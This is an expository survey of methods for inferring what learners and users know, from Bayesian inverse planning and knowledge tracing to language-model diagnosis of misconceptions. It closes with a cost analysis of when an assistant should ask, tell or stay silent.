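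The 2015 study tested whether diagnosis requires learners to work in a rigid format. Forty adults solved equations on a website that either rejected every wrong or inefficient step or let them write what they liked. Those with more freedom were less frustrated, and confidence in the diagnoses was about the same for most parameters. Confidence doesn't establish accuracy, though, and for mal-rules the obvious standard is an expert's reading of the same work. *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2020) compared the program's assessments with those of experienced teachers and found them consistent.

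*Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, 2019) extended the method to fractions. It estimated students' tendency to use two mal-rules, and the results were consistent with strategies people had identified by hand.

### Feedback on the weakest skill

In their 2016 paper, Rafferty and colleagues tested whether such a diagnosis helps people learn. They recruited 200 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and 164 completed all three sessions. In the first session, participants solved 24 equations, and the program estimated their skills from their solutions. In the second, half received feedback on their weakest estimated skill and half on a skill picked at random from five (planning was left out). The feedback consisted of a short video, twelve practice problems on that skill and twelve general ones.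 In the third session, participants solved another 24 equations.

The average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6, with no reliable difference between the two groups. There was no group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice. But when the researchers divided people by the feedback they had received, those who got feedback on a skill with an estimated proficiency below 0.85 improved more than those who got it on a skill above that level. The reported test statistic corresponds to a difference in gains of about half a standard deviation.

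Both results can be true because targeting could only matter for some of the participants. About 35 percent had already mastered every skill, so there was nothing useful to target, and 14 percent had mastered none, so feedback on any skill was suitable. Among the other 51 percent, who had mastered some skills but not others, targeted feedback raised scores by 5.3 problems and random feedback by 3.0, again a gap of about half a standard deviation. If targeting raises scores by an extra 2.3 problems for half the participants and has no effect on the rest, its average benefit is about 1.2 problems. Given how much individual gains varied, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect a benefit that small.

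The subgroup results are weaker evidence than the main result. Feedback on an unmastered skill was not randomly assigned, and people with unmastered skills tend to have more room to improve. The comparison among people with mixed skills is fairer because targeted feedback was randomly assigned within that group. However, its result depends on the mastery threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.07).

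The prior may also have made the targeting less accurate. With the 2015 prior, a skill the learner never used has an expected proficiency of 0.75, which counts as unmastered, and needs three correct uses to rise above 0.85. The program could therefore have chosen a skill because it had little data on it. Rafferty and colleagues suggest focusing on skills whose proficiency estimates are both low and certain.

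Adapting to what a learner believes has helped in a different setup, where the teacher chooses examples. In *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024), a program inferred students' beliefs and picked examples to correct them. Human learners did better with examples chosen by this program or by language models than with random ones.

### A wrong model of a device

People can also have false beliefs about what an action does, and choose actions that would work if those beliefs were true. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths had 25 people learn to steer a spaceship with unlabelled buttons, then plan flights to given places. A program inferred what each person thought the buttons did from the ones they pressed. For 73 percent of the flight plans, its best guess matched the belief the person entered in a menu. Stated beliefs are a more direct check than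 the onlookers' ratings used in the food-truck experiments. The researchers also used 127 students' purchases in a biology game to infer how many of each of two cell parts each student considered ideal. These estimates predicted the students' scores on a later test.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a program that infers a user's misconception from their actions and then compensates for it. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The program assumes that players act almost optimally for the physics they have in mind, so it looks for the physics that would make their actions sensible. It found a version of the game that ran more slowly than the real one.

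The program then uses this imagined physics to work out where the player expects the lander to go next, and picks the action that will take it there:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(T_{\text{believed}}(\cdot \mid s, a_{\text{player}})\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s, a')\big).$$

Here *s* is the current state, each *T* gives the probabilities of the next state, and *D*ₖₗ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a player fires no engine because she expects the lander to drift gently, when it would actually drop fast, the program may fire the main engine for her.

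With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (*p* < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

It is less certain that the program had found a false belief. The assistance cut the lander's average speed by 30 percent, which might help anyone with slow reactions, and the study did not compare it with simply slowing the game down. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. In addition, the program initially helped each player using a model fitted to earlier players, though a model fitted afterwards to the player's own data came out the same.

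Compensating for a mistaken belief also leaves it uncorrected. Players with assistance agreed more strongly that they understood the game's physics, although the assistance had only made the lander behave as they expected. That may be fine for a prosthetic arm whose assistance is always on, but a student pilot needs to learn the real physics.

The method requires knowing the player's goal, for the same reason as in the example of the keys and the scissors. If every player were aiming for one spot, a belief that all buttons lead there would explain any action. The researchers therefore used nine landing sites and knew the player's goal each time.

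### Classifiers trained on labelled answers

Another approach learns from examples labelled by experts, without a model of planning. The largest recent test was MAP (Charting Student Math Misunderstandings), a 2025 competition on the machine-learning site Kaggle. According to The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025), more than 1,850 teams took part. Given a multiple-choice question from Eedi, a student's answer and the student's written explanation, each team's program had to predict the label a trained annotator had assigned: a correct explanation, a particular misconception, or some other error.

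Each program could make three guesses per answer, scoring 1 if the first was right, 1/2 if the second was and 1/3 if the third was. The average over all answers is called MAP@3, for "mean average precision". The best programs scored above 0.948. A score at that level means the first guess was right for 90 to 95 percent of answers.

This is impressive, but the training and test data shared the same 15 questions, and programs could limit their guesses to misconceptions that annotators had already found for each question. The scores therefore show that a classifier can recognise known mistakes on known questions. The Learning Agency notes that nobody has yet tested how well the programs handle new ones. The winning entries also combined several language models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, so they need a lot of computation for a task like marking homework.

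### Language models and flawed reasoning

Language models can attempt a diagnosis without labelled examples, but solving a problem is a different skill from working out how someone else got it wrong. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) encodes 101 documented mal-rules as small programs that produce a wrong solution line by line. One of them takes √(*a*² + *b*²) to be *a* + *b*. A language model is given one wrong answer, such as 13 for √(8² + 25), and has to predict the same student's answer to another problem. If that problem asks for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 north, the mal-rule gives 11.

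Nine open models solved 66 percent of the problems but predicted only 40 percent of the wrong answers when the second problem took a different form from the first. Seeing the student's steps raised this to 46 percent, which supports the premise of inverse planning that steps reveal more than answers. When the models received a verbal description of the mal-rule (the student's faulty procedure) instead of an example, they predicted only 32 percent. The simulated students apply the same mal-rule every time, so real students should be harder to predict.

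Models also have trouble finding the mistake. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) report that leading models of the time struggled to locate the first wrong step even with a correct solution to compare against. A model that notices an error may still fail to identify the misconception behind it. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models in *MisconceptDialogue*, and the model best at noticing errors in a mixture of right and wrong work was the worst at naming the misconception. The model best at diagnosis picked the right one of 55 misconceptions 54.5 percent of the time. More capable models do better. In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026), large reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 were the best at diagnosing programming misconceptions. They too were better at choosing a misconception from a list than at describing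 it freely.

Flawed reasoning is hardest to catch when the answer is right. One student worked out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and putting a minus sign in front "since there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct, but the same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied such cases in Eedi data. Gemini 3 Flash detected 84 percent of them, while a small classifier trained on Eedi answers detected 57 percent.

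Correct answers that hide a misconception are rare, so even the better result produces mostly false alarms. Among 1,000 answers, about 600 are right for sound reasons and 16 are right despite a misconception. Gemini would catch 13 of the 16 and wrongly flag 36 of the 600, almost three false alarms for each case it catches. Imran and Bulathwela put the figure at about four. Better questions may help more than better models, since two of the 15 questions accounted for 71 percent of the cases. Changing the numbers in those two questions so that the common wrong method gives a wrong answer would reveal most of these misconceptions.

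### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning for algebra | A list of actions and mal-rules, and the learner's written steps | Any wrong rule that is not on the list |
| Inferring a wrong model of a device | A simulator, the settings a user might misjudge, and sessions with known goals | Beliefs that the settings can't express, or that change during use |
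| Trained classifier | Thousands of answers labelled by experts | New questions and unlabelled misconceptions |
| Prompted language model | The question and the student's work, ideally with a list of candidates | Flawed reasoning, especially behind a right answer |

Inverse planning needs a list of mal-rules, which takes a lot of work to compile. *Assessing Mathematics Misunderstandings via Bayesian Inverse Planning* describes this as the bottleneck in moving to a new subject. For fractions, the researchers avoided the work by reusing an existing model of students' mistakes. *MalruleLib* could serve the same purpose for much of school mathematics, because its programs already generate the lines that each mal-rule would produce. But Chen and colleagues took their mal-rules from 67 research publications, and most things people ask for help with, such as a tax form or a new piece of software,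 have no comparable catalogue of mistakes.

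## Estimating knowledge from conversation

Someone who asks for help with a tax form rarely gives an assistant test answers or written steps to analyse. The assistant has to estimate what the person knows from the conversation, where people reveal their knowledge only in passing while trying to get something done.

### What people's wording reveals

Vocabulary is the most obvious sign of knowledge, because people who know a subject tend to use its terms. Kostric and colleagues collected conversations from RecQuest, a shopping game in which players tell a chatbot what they need. Players who scored in the top fifth on a quiz about the product used words such as "autofocus" and "brake", while the bottom fifth used more general ones such as "good" and "comfort". The top fifth also mentioned more product features, 9.0 per conversation against 6.8.

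But they also wrote more, averaging 10.7 messages of 17.3 words per conversation, compared with 9.9 messages of 14.0 words in the bottom fifth. That is roughly 185 words against 138, so both groups mentioned about five features per 100 words. A program that counts technical terms may therefore mostly measure how much someone writes. People also repeat words from the task they were given. "Bird" was typical of novices looking for a camera, and one of the game's stories asked players to find a camera for photographing birds.

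Questions have *presuppositions*, things the person takes for granted in asking. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to list what chatbot users seemed to know and not know. Someone who asks how to manage diabetes, for instance, knows that it is a disease needing daily management, but not what the steps are. Presuppositions can also expose a false belief. If a builder asks whether to cut the brace at exactly 7 feet or leave an inch for the saw, his question shows that he thinks the brace's length is the sum of the sides.

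Requests for clarification are harder to interpret. Person, Graesser and colleagues (1994), in *Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring*, analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates on research methods. One student asked "What is a main effect?", which suggests ignorance. Another, looking at a graph, said she thought the lines had to intersect for an interaction to be significant, which was a false belief. Of the questions that arose from a problem in the student's knowledge, 79 percent were of the second kind, prompted by a contradiction or something unexpected, and 17 percent came from a plain gap.

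Person and colleagues then compared what students did in the sessions with their exam scores.

| What the student did | Correlation with exam score |
|---|---|
| Asked more questions | −0.22 |
| Asked a larger share of questions because of a gap or contradiction | 0.15 |
| Asked a larger share of questions about causes, reasons or procedures | 0.44 |
| Gave a larger share of wrong, vague or missing answers | −0.52 |
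| Said "yes" more often when asked "Do you understand?" | 0.07 |
| Said "no" more often when asked "Do you understand?" | 0.42 |

The quality of students' answers to the tutor's questions was the best evidence of what they knew. The number of questions they asked was weak evidence, and "yes, I understand" was almost no evidence at all. Better students more often said that they did not understand, probably because it takes some knowledge of a subject to notice a gap in it.

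These correlations are imprecise because there were only 27 students. The plausible range for the last one is about 0.05 to 0.69. Only a tenth of the exam questions covered material from the sessions, so the scores reflect how well a student did in the course more than what they knew about the topic under discussion. Even so, the ranking is a problem for assistants, because in most of their conversations the user asks the questions.

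### What silence shows

When the tutors asked "Do you understand?", students said yes 57 percent of the time, said no 7 percent of the time, and didn't answer the other 36 percent. Person and colleagues give several reasons why a student might not admit to being confused. Admitting it can sound like criticism of the tutor's explanation or make the student look ignorant, and many students don't notice that they haven't understood.

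How much an assistant can infer from a user's silence depends on how often a user who didn't know would have spoken up. Suppose an assistant tells 100 builders to "square the frame", which means making its corners right angles. Sixty know this, 25 have no idea what it means, and 15 wrongly believe it means making all four sides equal. One in five of the 25 asks, but only one in 50 of the other 75 does, because they all think they know.

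| | Before | If the builder asks | If the builder stays silent | If silent, and four in five of those with no idea would ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the term | 60% | 18% | 63% | 75% |
| Has no idea | 25% | 77% | 21% | 6% |
| Has a false belief | 15% | 5% | 16% | 19% |

A question is strong evidence of ignorance, while silence hardly changes the estimate. If people ask freely, as in the last column, silence makes ignorance much less likely, but it raises the probability of a false belief, because people who hold one are as unlikely to ask as people who know. An assistant that treats silence as understanding will miss the builders who are about to make the wrong frame. It could ask builders directly, but that would interrupt them.

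### How well human tutors do

Programs that estimate knowledge from conversation can naturally be compared with human tutors. Jeong, Siler and Chi (1997), in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?*, had 11 undergraduates in biology or nursing each teach two eighth graders how blood circulates. Twice during a session, the student drew the path of the blood while the tutor drew what they thought the student believed. Equipment failures left 15 usable pairs.

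The tutors noticed 63 percent of the correct facts that their students were missing, but only 7 percent of the false ideas that the students expressed. They identified the student's overall picture of the circulation 82 percent of the time when it was correct and 15 percent of the time when it wasn't. Those percentages fit 30 drawings, 17 of them correct, with the tutors right about 14 of the correct drawings and 2 of the other 13. They would have been right about 17 drawings instead of 16 if they had assumed that every student had the correct picture.

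With their second student, the tutors could only prompt for explanations, without supplying any content. They noticed 13 percent of the false ideas, compared with none in the first session, when they taught as they liked. Listening to explanations probably helped, but practice from the first session may have helped too.

Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues (2010), in *Do Tutors' Content Knowledge and Beliefs About Learning Influence Their Assessment*, found the same bias in 22 biology students who each tutored a German seventh grader. Afterwards, the seventh graders took a 25-question test in which every wrong option matched a particular misconception, and the tutors predicted their tutees' answers.

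| | Tutees' answers | Tutors' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 58% |
| Wrong | 43% | 26% |
| Don't know | 8% | 16% |

The tutors underestimated how often tutees held false beliefs, so they overestimated both the tutees' knowledge and their ignorance. They predicted the tutee's exact answer to 43 percent of the questions. If they had predicted a correct answer every time, they would have matched 49 percent of the tutees' answers but missed every misconception.

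Tutors who predicted more accurately had tutees who understood the circulatory system better at the end (a correlation of 0.59). Herppich and colleagues conclude that accurate assessment seems to matter for effective tutoring. However, a tutor who mostly expects right answers will be more accurate about a tutee who gives them, so the tutees' good understanding may partly explain the tutors' accuracy. Tutors who knew more biology also predicted more accurately (a correlation of 0.47).

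*Does Teaching Experience Help?* (Herppich, Wittwer and colleagues, 2011) compared two groups of tutors, 21 biology teachers with an average of 13 years of experience and 25 university students. The teachers were not significantly more accurate than the students at estimating what their tutees knew. At the end of the session, the tutees' drawings scored 7.9 on a scale from 0 to 11, while the tutors expected 10.1. Spending more time with the tutee didn't improve the tutors' accuracy. Their average overestimate was 1.6 points midway and 2.1 at the end, while their confidence in their assessments rose. The teachers did have a better sense of when they were wrong, as only the teachers' confidence was related to their accuracy.

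The usual explanation is that tutors start from their own correct understanding and don't adjust it enough for the student. Jeong and colleagues wrote that tutors seemed to assume students knew whatever they had been told. A program that marks a topic as known after explaining it would make the same mistake.

### Knowledge tracing in tutoring dialogues

Tutoring conversations contain questions and answers, so a program can treat them as an informal test. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) use one language model to turn the conversation into labelled answers and another to trace the student's knowledge.

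1. GPT-4o goes through the whole dialogue, summarises each exchange, and labels each student reply as right, wrong or neither. "Neither" covers exchanges such as small talk or encouragement.
2. In separate steps, it labels the skills that each of the tutor's questions requires. It chooses them from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, by narrowing down from 11 broad areas to individual standards.
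3. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the conversation up to the tutor's next question. For each skill, it estimates the probability that the student has mastered it, by comparing its raw scores *v* for the words "True" and "False" as the next word:

$$P(\text{mastered}) = \frac{e^{v_{\text{True}}}}{e^{v_{\text{True}}} + e^{v_{\text{False}}}}$$

4. The average of these probabilities is the predicted chance of a right answer. Training adjusts the small model so that its predictions match GPT-4o's labels.

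In one dialogue, the tutor gives two points, X and Z, and asks the student to find a point Y between them such that XY is three times as long as YZ. The tutor first asks what information matters. The model's mastery estimates for the four skills this question involves are 0.47, 0.47, 0.56 and 0.62, which average 0.53, and the student correctly works out the distance from X to Z. The tutor then asks how to use this distance to find Y. The estimates for the two remaining skills are 0.32 and 0.35, and the student wrongly divides the distance by 3 instead of 4.

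Both predictions were good, but the estimates for the same two skills had fallen from 0.56 and 0.62 even though the student had just answered correctly. They fell because the second question was harder. The model's mastery estimate is closer to the chance that the student will answer this particular question correctly.

Scarlatos and colleagues tested the method, LLMKT, on two collections of mathematics dialogues. The first contains 153 conversations between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. The second, MathDial, has 2,823 conversations in which people tutored students simulated by GPT-3.5.

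| Model | Accuracy, Khanmigo | AUC, Khanmigo | Accuracy, MathDial | AUC, MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 57.8% | 0.500 | 52.6% | 0.500 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 51.0% | 0.525 | 60.7% | 0.642 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 52.6% | 0.532 | 59.9% | 0.632 |
| LLMKT | 58.0% | 0.658 | 68.4% | 0.767 |

The classical methods failed on the Khanmigo conversations, which had 623 labelled replies across 164 skills, far too few to fit parameters for each skill. LLMKT was no more accurate there than always predicting "right", but its AUC was above chance, so it could partly distinguish right replies from wrong ones. On MathDial, LLMKT clearly beat both that baseline and the classical methods.

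Part of LLMKT's lead over the classical methods may come from estimating the difficulty of the tutor's next question rather than the student's knowledge. LLMKT receives the text of that question, while the classical methods receive only skill labels and past results. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that predicts from the question alone.

The labels also limit the method. Mathematics teachers who checked a sample agreed with 93 percent of GPT-4o's right-or-wrong labels. On the last reply of each Khanmigo dialogue, however, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76 percent over the full collection and 83 percent in the sample that the teachers also labelled, where their own accuracy was 86 percent. The teachers rated its skill labels at 3.3 out of 4 but gave identical ratings only 35 percent of the time, so it isn't always clear which skill a question tests. Adak and colleagues warn that wrong or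 overly broad skills produce mastery estimates that are consistent with each other but no use for teaching. GPT-4o also labelled each exchange using the whole conversation, including later turns that a tutor wouldn't have during a lesson.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, address the mixing of mastery and difficulty by estimating them separately. One prompt asks a language model whether the student's current ability is "GOOD" or "BAD", and another asks whether the tutor's next question is "HARD" or "EASY". The differences between the raw scores for these words give an ability *θ* and a difficulty *d*, which go into the formula from item response theory:

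$$\theta = v_{\text{GOOD}} - v_{\text{BAD}}, \qquad d = v_{\text{HARD}} - v_{\text{EASY}}, \qquad P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - d)}}$$

Training also sets *α*, which determines how strongly the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction.

The new version predicted only slightly better than LLMKT. On 393 conversations between real tutors and students on Eedi, its AUC was 0.653, compared with 0.649 for LLMKT and 0.518 to 0.562 for five classical neural models. On MathDial, its AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.760 for LLMKT and 0.606 to 0.634 for the classical models.

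It would be preferable because a tutor can interpret its two numbers, difficulty and ability. The difficulty estimates have some support because they correlated at 0.37 with the share of wrong replies across skills. The ability estimates are more doubtful. In one Eedi dialogue, a student has to interpret a diagram of a bar divided into four boxes, with the number 15 spanning three of them. She gets four of five questions wrong, yet her estimated ability rises after every exchange, from 0.22 to 0.63. Huang and colleagues interpret this as gradual learning with the tutor's help, but in her last reply she still thinks that the 15 spans one box.

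The formula allows another explanation, because its prediction depends only on *θ* − *d*. If both numbers drift upwards by the same amount during a conversation, the predictions stay the same and training can't correct the drift. Ordinary item response theory limits this problem by giving each question the same difficulty for everybody, but here the language model estimates a new difficulty for every exchange. Beck and Chang found the same kind of ambiguity in Bayesian knowledge tracing.

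Both methods also did much better with simulated students than with real ones. The amount of training data can't fully explain the gap, because Eedi had 1,573 training dialogues and MathDial had 2,235. It may be easier to infer what simulated users know. In the comparison by Liu, Yun and colleagues, real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also tended to disclose more about themselves and gave more positive feedback. An AUC of about 0.65 is therefore the better guide to how these methods would do with real students.

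### Sorting shoppers by expertise

Outside tutoring, nobody marks the user's messages right or wrong. RecQuest tests whether a language model can still estimate how much someone knows. Its 515 conversations cover bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes and smartwatches. Each participant received a short story about a need, such as photographing birds at a nature reserve, and had to talk to a chatbot to work out which of 50 products the story described. A correct choice earned an extra £1.

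Before playing, people rated themselves as novices, intermediates or experts, then took a true-or-false quiz of 30 statements about the product. Self-ratings and quiz scores were only weakly related. People in the top fifth of quiz scores found the right product 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent for the bottom fifth. But self-rated novices did better than self-rated experts, finding it 44.4 percent of the time compared with 36.4 percent.

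Kostric and colleagues attribute the reversal to overconfidence and conclude that the quiz is the more reliable measure. The success rates are weak evidence for this, because with about 100 people in each of the two quiz groups, a gap of 4.5 points could easily be due to chance. Success also varied much more by product, from 29 percent for cameras to 68 percent for bicycles. The better argument for the quiz is that self-ratings mostly measure confidence.

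The researchers then tried three prompts asking language models to classify users as novice, intermediate or expert from the conversation alone. Users who scored in the bottom fifth on the quiz counted as novices, those in the top fifth as experts and the rest as intermediate.

- Holistic: the model receives the whole conversation and gives one overall judgment.
- Evidence-based: the model first lists the technical phrases that the user introduced, then bases its judgment on them. This reduces the credit for words borrowed from the chatbot.
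- Incremental: the model updates its judgment after each message, but may only raise it or leave it unchanged.

The last rule keeps the estimate stable but makes early mistakes permanent. If a model has a 5 percent chance of wrongly raising its estimate at each turn, it has about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten turns.

The table shows the share of users that each model put in the right level, with and without three example conversations in the prompt.

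| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, with examples | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 30.5% | 37.8% | 35.4% | 49.0% |
| Evidence-based | 33.9% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 21.3% |
| Incremental | 35.9% | 34.9% | 36.4% | 49.0% |

Two smaller models that the researchers trained on 310 of the conversations did slightly better, at 51.9 and 52.4 percent.

Kostric and colleagues don't report a base-rate baseline, but their definitions imply one. About 60 percent of users are intermediate, so a program that always answers "intermediate" should be right about 60 percent of the time, more often than any model they tested. Such a program would never find a novice, so the average F1 score over the three levels is a fairer measure. Always answering "intermediate" would score 0.25, guessing at random in the right proportions would score 0.33, and the best model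 scored 0.38. The conversations may therefore contain some usable evidence of expertise, but these models extracted very little of it. Both prompted models are now old and much weaker than current ones, and the dataset is public, so researchers could easily repeat the test with newer models.

### Estimating expertise from years of messages

A short conversation may contain too little evidence of what a person knows. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) used a much longer record of 27,188 messages that 43 people had posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, over seven and a half years. Seven language models extracted technical terms from each person's channels and graded the person's knowledge of each term as unknown, maybe known or known. Twenty-seven of the people then rated their own knowledge of the extracted terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' grades.

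| Model | Mean error, in points | Median error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7 | 16.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| o3 | 32.7 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.4 | 30.0 |

The average error of 21 points is hard to interpret because Watanabe and Ishimaru give no baseline and don't report how the self-ratings were distributed. If people used the whole scale evenly, always guessing 50 would produce an average error of 25 points, which is better than five of the seven models. If the ratings were spread evenly between 50 and 100, always guessing 75 would produce an average error of only 12.5 points, which is better than all seven. The second case is plausible because people rated only terms that had come up in their own channels, and they are likely to know many of those. The study therefore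 doesn't establish that any of the models had learned something about an individual.

Using self-ratings as the truth causes further problems. Two engineers who know Python equally well might rate themselves 50 and 80. A model that correctly rates them as equal, at 65 each, is off by 15 points both times, and more evidence about their Python knowledge would not reduce the average error. The study can also count a wrong estimate as accurate. An engineer who is confidently wrong about a technology will write about it confidently and rate himself highly, so a model that mistakes his confidence for knowledge will produce an estimate close to his own rating.

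Having more messages from a person didn't improve the estimates much. The number per person ranged from 3 to 10,819, with a median of 208. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to make large errors for people who had written very little, but beyond that its errors didn't steadily decline. Watanabe and Ishimaru point out that much of what people write at work is coordination, small talk and brief acknowledgements, and that people know many things they never mention in chat. The noise in the self-ratings could also hide a real improvement, since it stays the same however many messages a model receives. Testing against quiz scores instead of self-ratings would show which explanation is right.

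## Deciding whether to ask, tell or stay silent

An estimate of what someone knows matters only if it changes what a helper does. A helper who suspects a mistake can correct it, ask a question, or say nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the mistake is and on the downsides of each option.

### Comparing the options

An assistant sees that a builder is about to cut a brace. If he has the wrong length in mind, a correction will save him 10 minutes of work. Reading the explanation takes him 2 minutes, whether or not he needs it. Answering "How long are you making it?" takes half a minute, and the assistant then explains only if his answer is wrong. If *p* is the probability that he is wrong, the average number of minutes saved is

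$$\text{silence} = 0, \qquad \text{telling} = 10p - 2, \qquad \text{asking} = p(10-2) - 0.5 = 8p - 0.5.$$

| Chance that he is wrong | Stay silent | Ask | Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The assistant does best to stay silent when *p* is below 0.0625, ask when it is between 0.0625 and 0.75, and tell when it is above 0.75. The *value of information* is how much the expected outcome improves when the assistant learns whether the builder is wrong, minus the time spent finding out. It peaks at *p* = 0.2, where telling and silence are equally good and asking saves 1.1 minutes on average. A question that took more than 1.6 minutes to answer would never be worth asking.

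Asking beats silence when *p* exceeds the time asking takes divided by the net time a needed correction saves, here 0.5/8. If a wrong cut would waste 100 minutes instead of 10, this threshold falls to about 0.005, so the assistant should nearly always say something. The upper threshold, above which telling beats asking, is one minus the time asking takes divided by the time telling takes. Here that is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75, however much time a wrong cut would waste.

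The calculation assumes that the builder's answer always shows whether the builder is wrong. A vaguer question, such as "Are you happy with your measurements?", might reveal only 60 percent of the builders who are wrong and make 10 percent of the others sound unsure. Asking would then save 5*p* − 0.7 minutes and would be the best option only when *p* is between 0.14 and 0.26. A helper whose questions are this vague should mostly choose between telling and staying silent.

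### What overconfidence costs

A wrong estimate does no harm if it leads to the same choice as the right one. The tutors that Herppich and colleagues studied expected wrong answers to 26 percent of questions, but the actual figure was 43 percent. With the costs above, asking is the best choice at either figure.

Overconfidence does more harm because it pushes estimates towards 0 or 1, where the assistant stops asking. Suppose it gives each of 100 builders a 2 percent chance of being wrong, but 20 of them are wrong. It stays silent and saves no time. Asking all 100 would have taken 50 minutes and explaining to the 20 another 40, but the corrections would have saved 200, for a net gain of 110 minutes. Overconfidence near 1 can be harmless. If the assistant gives builders a 98 percent chance of being wrong and the true figure is 80 percent, telling them is still the best choice.

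With these costs, then, the expensive mistake is being too sure that people are right, and human tutors tend to err in that direction.

### Choosing a question

A useful diagnostic question is one that people with different knowledge answer differently. *Expected information gain* measures this as the average reduction in uncertainty. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no matter with probability *p* is its entropy in bits,

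$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the matter is certain. The expected gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

An assistant that thinks a user is equally likely to be an expert or a novice starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. It could ask a question that 90 percent of experts and 20 percent of novices answer correctly. A right answer, which has a 55 percent chance, raises the probability that the user is an expert to 0.82 and leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty. A wrong answer lowers that probability to 0.11 and leaves 0.50 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is 0.60 bits, so asking the question reduces uncertainty by about 0.40 bits on average.

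A question that 95 percent of experts and 80 percent of novices answer correctly provides only about 0.04 bits of information about whether a user is an expert. A wrong answer would be fairly good evidence that the user is a novice, but seven in eight users answer correctly, and a correct answer raises the probability that the user is an expert only from 0.50 to 0.54.

After every answer, a computerized adaptive test updates its estimate of the person's ability and picks a question that is informative at that level. In basic item response theory, a question adds precision equal to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the person's chance of answering correctly. This is highest, at 0.25, when that chance is 50 percent. A question she has an 88 percent chance of getting right adds about 0.105, so it takes about 38 such questions to add as much precision as 16 at 50 percent.

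Information gain doesn't depend on how the information will be used. Suppose the answer to a question would move the builder's chance of being wrong from 0.90 to either 0.80 or 0.97. Asking would reduce uncertainty on average, but the assistant should explain in both cases. Test designers can choose questions for information gain alone because a test is supposed to measure ability, but an assistant should stop asking once no likely answer would change its reply.

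### Asking about expertise before answering

Adaptive tests draw on banks of questions that many people have already answered. An assistant has no such bank for most subjects, so a language model has to write the questions and interpret the replies. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) presents PASSING, a system that works this way.

Cao and Huang first checked whether a user's opening question alone reveals enough about their expertise. In five separate runs, GPT-4o rated the writer of each question on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or answered "unknown". Agreement between the runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, was 41 for hard questions from 14 disciplines and 31 for questions from a school science exam. Cao and Huang also point out that anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web.

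PASSING therefore asks before it answers.

1. It drafts an answer and maps the concepts a reader would need to understand it.
2. It picks one of 13 strategies for what to ask and one of 8 for how to phrase it. A language model had derived these strategies from practice conversations with simulated users.
3. It uses the reply to fill in a form with five headings, such as what the user knows and how they make decisions.
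4. Once the form is full, or PASSING reaches a limit on questions, it estimates the user's level and writes an answer to suit.

It needed 1.2 questions on average. With GPT-4o, it placed 77 percent of simulated users at the right level on the hard questions and 87 percent on the school science questions. Methods that asked nothing scored between 16 and 22 percent, about the same as guessing among five levels. This gap is not very informative, though, because a user at any level could ask the same question, and methods that asked nothing had little else to go on.

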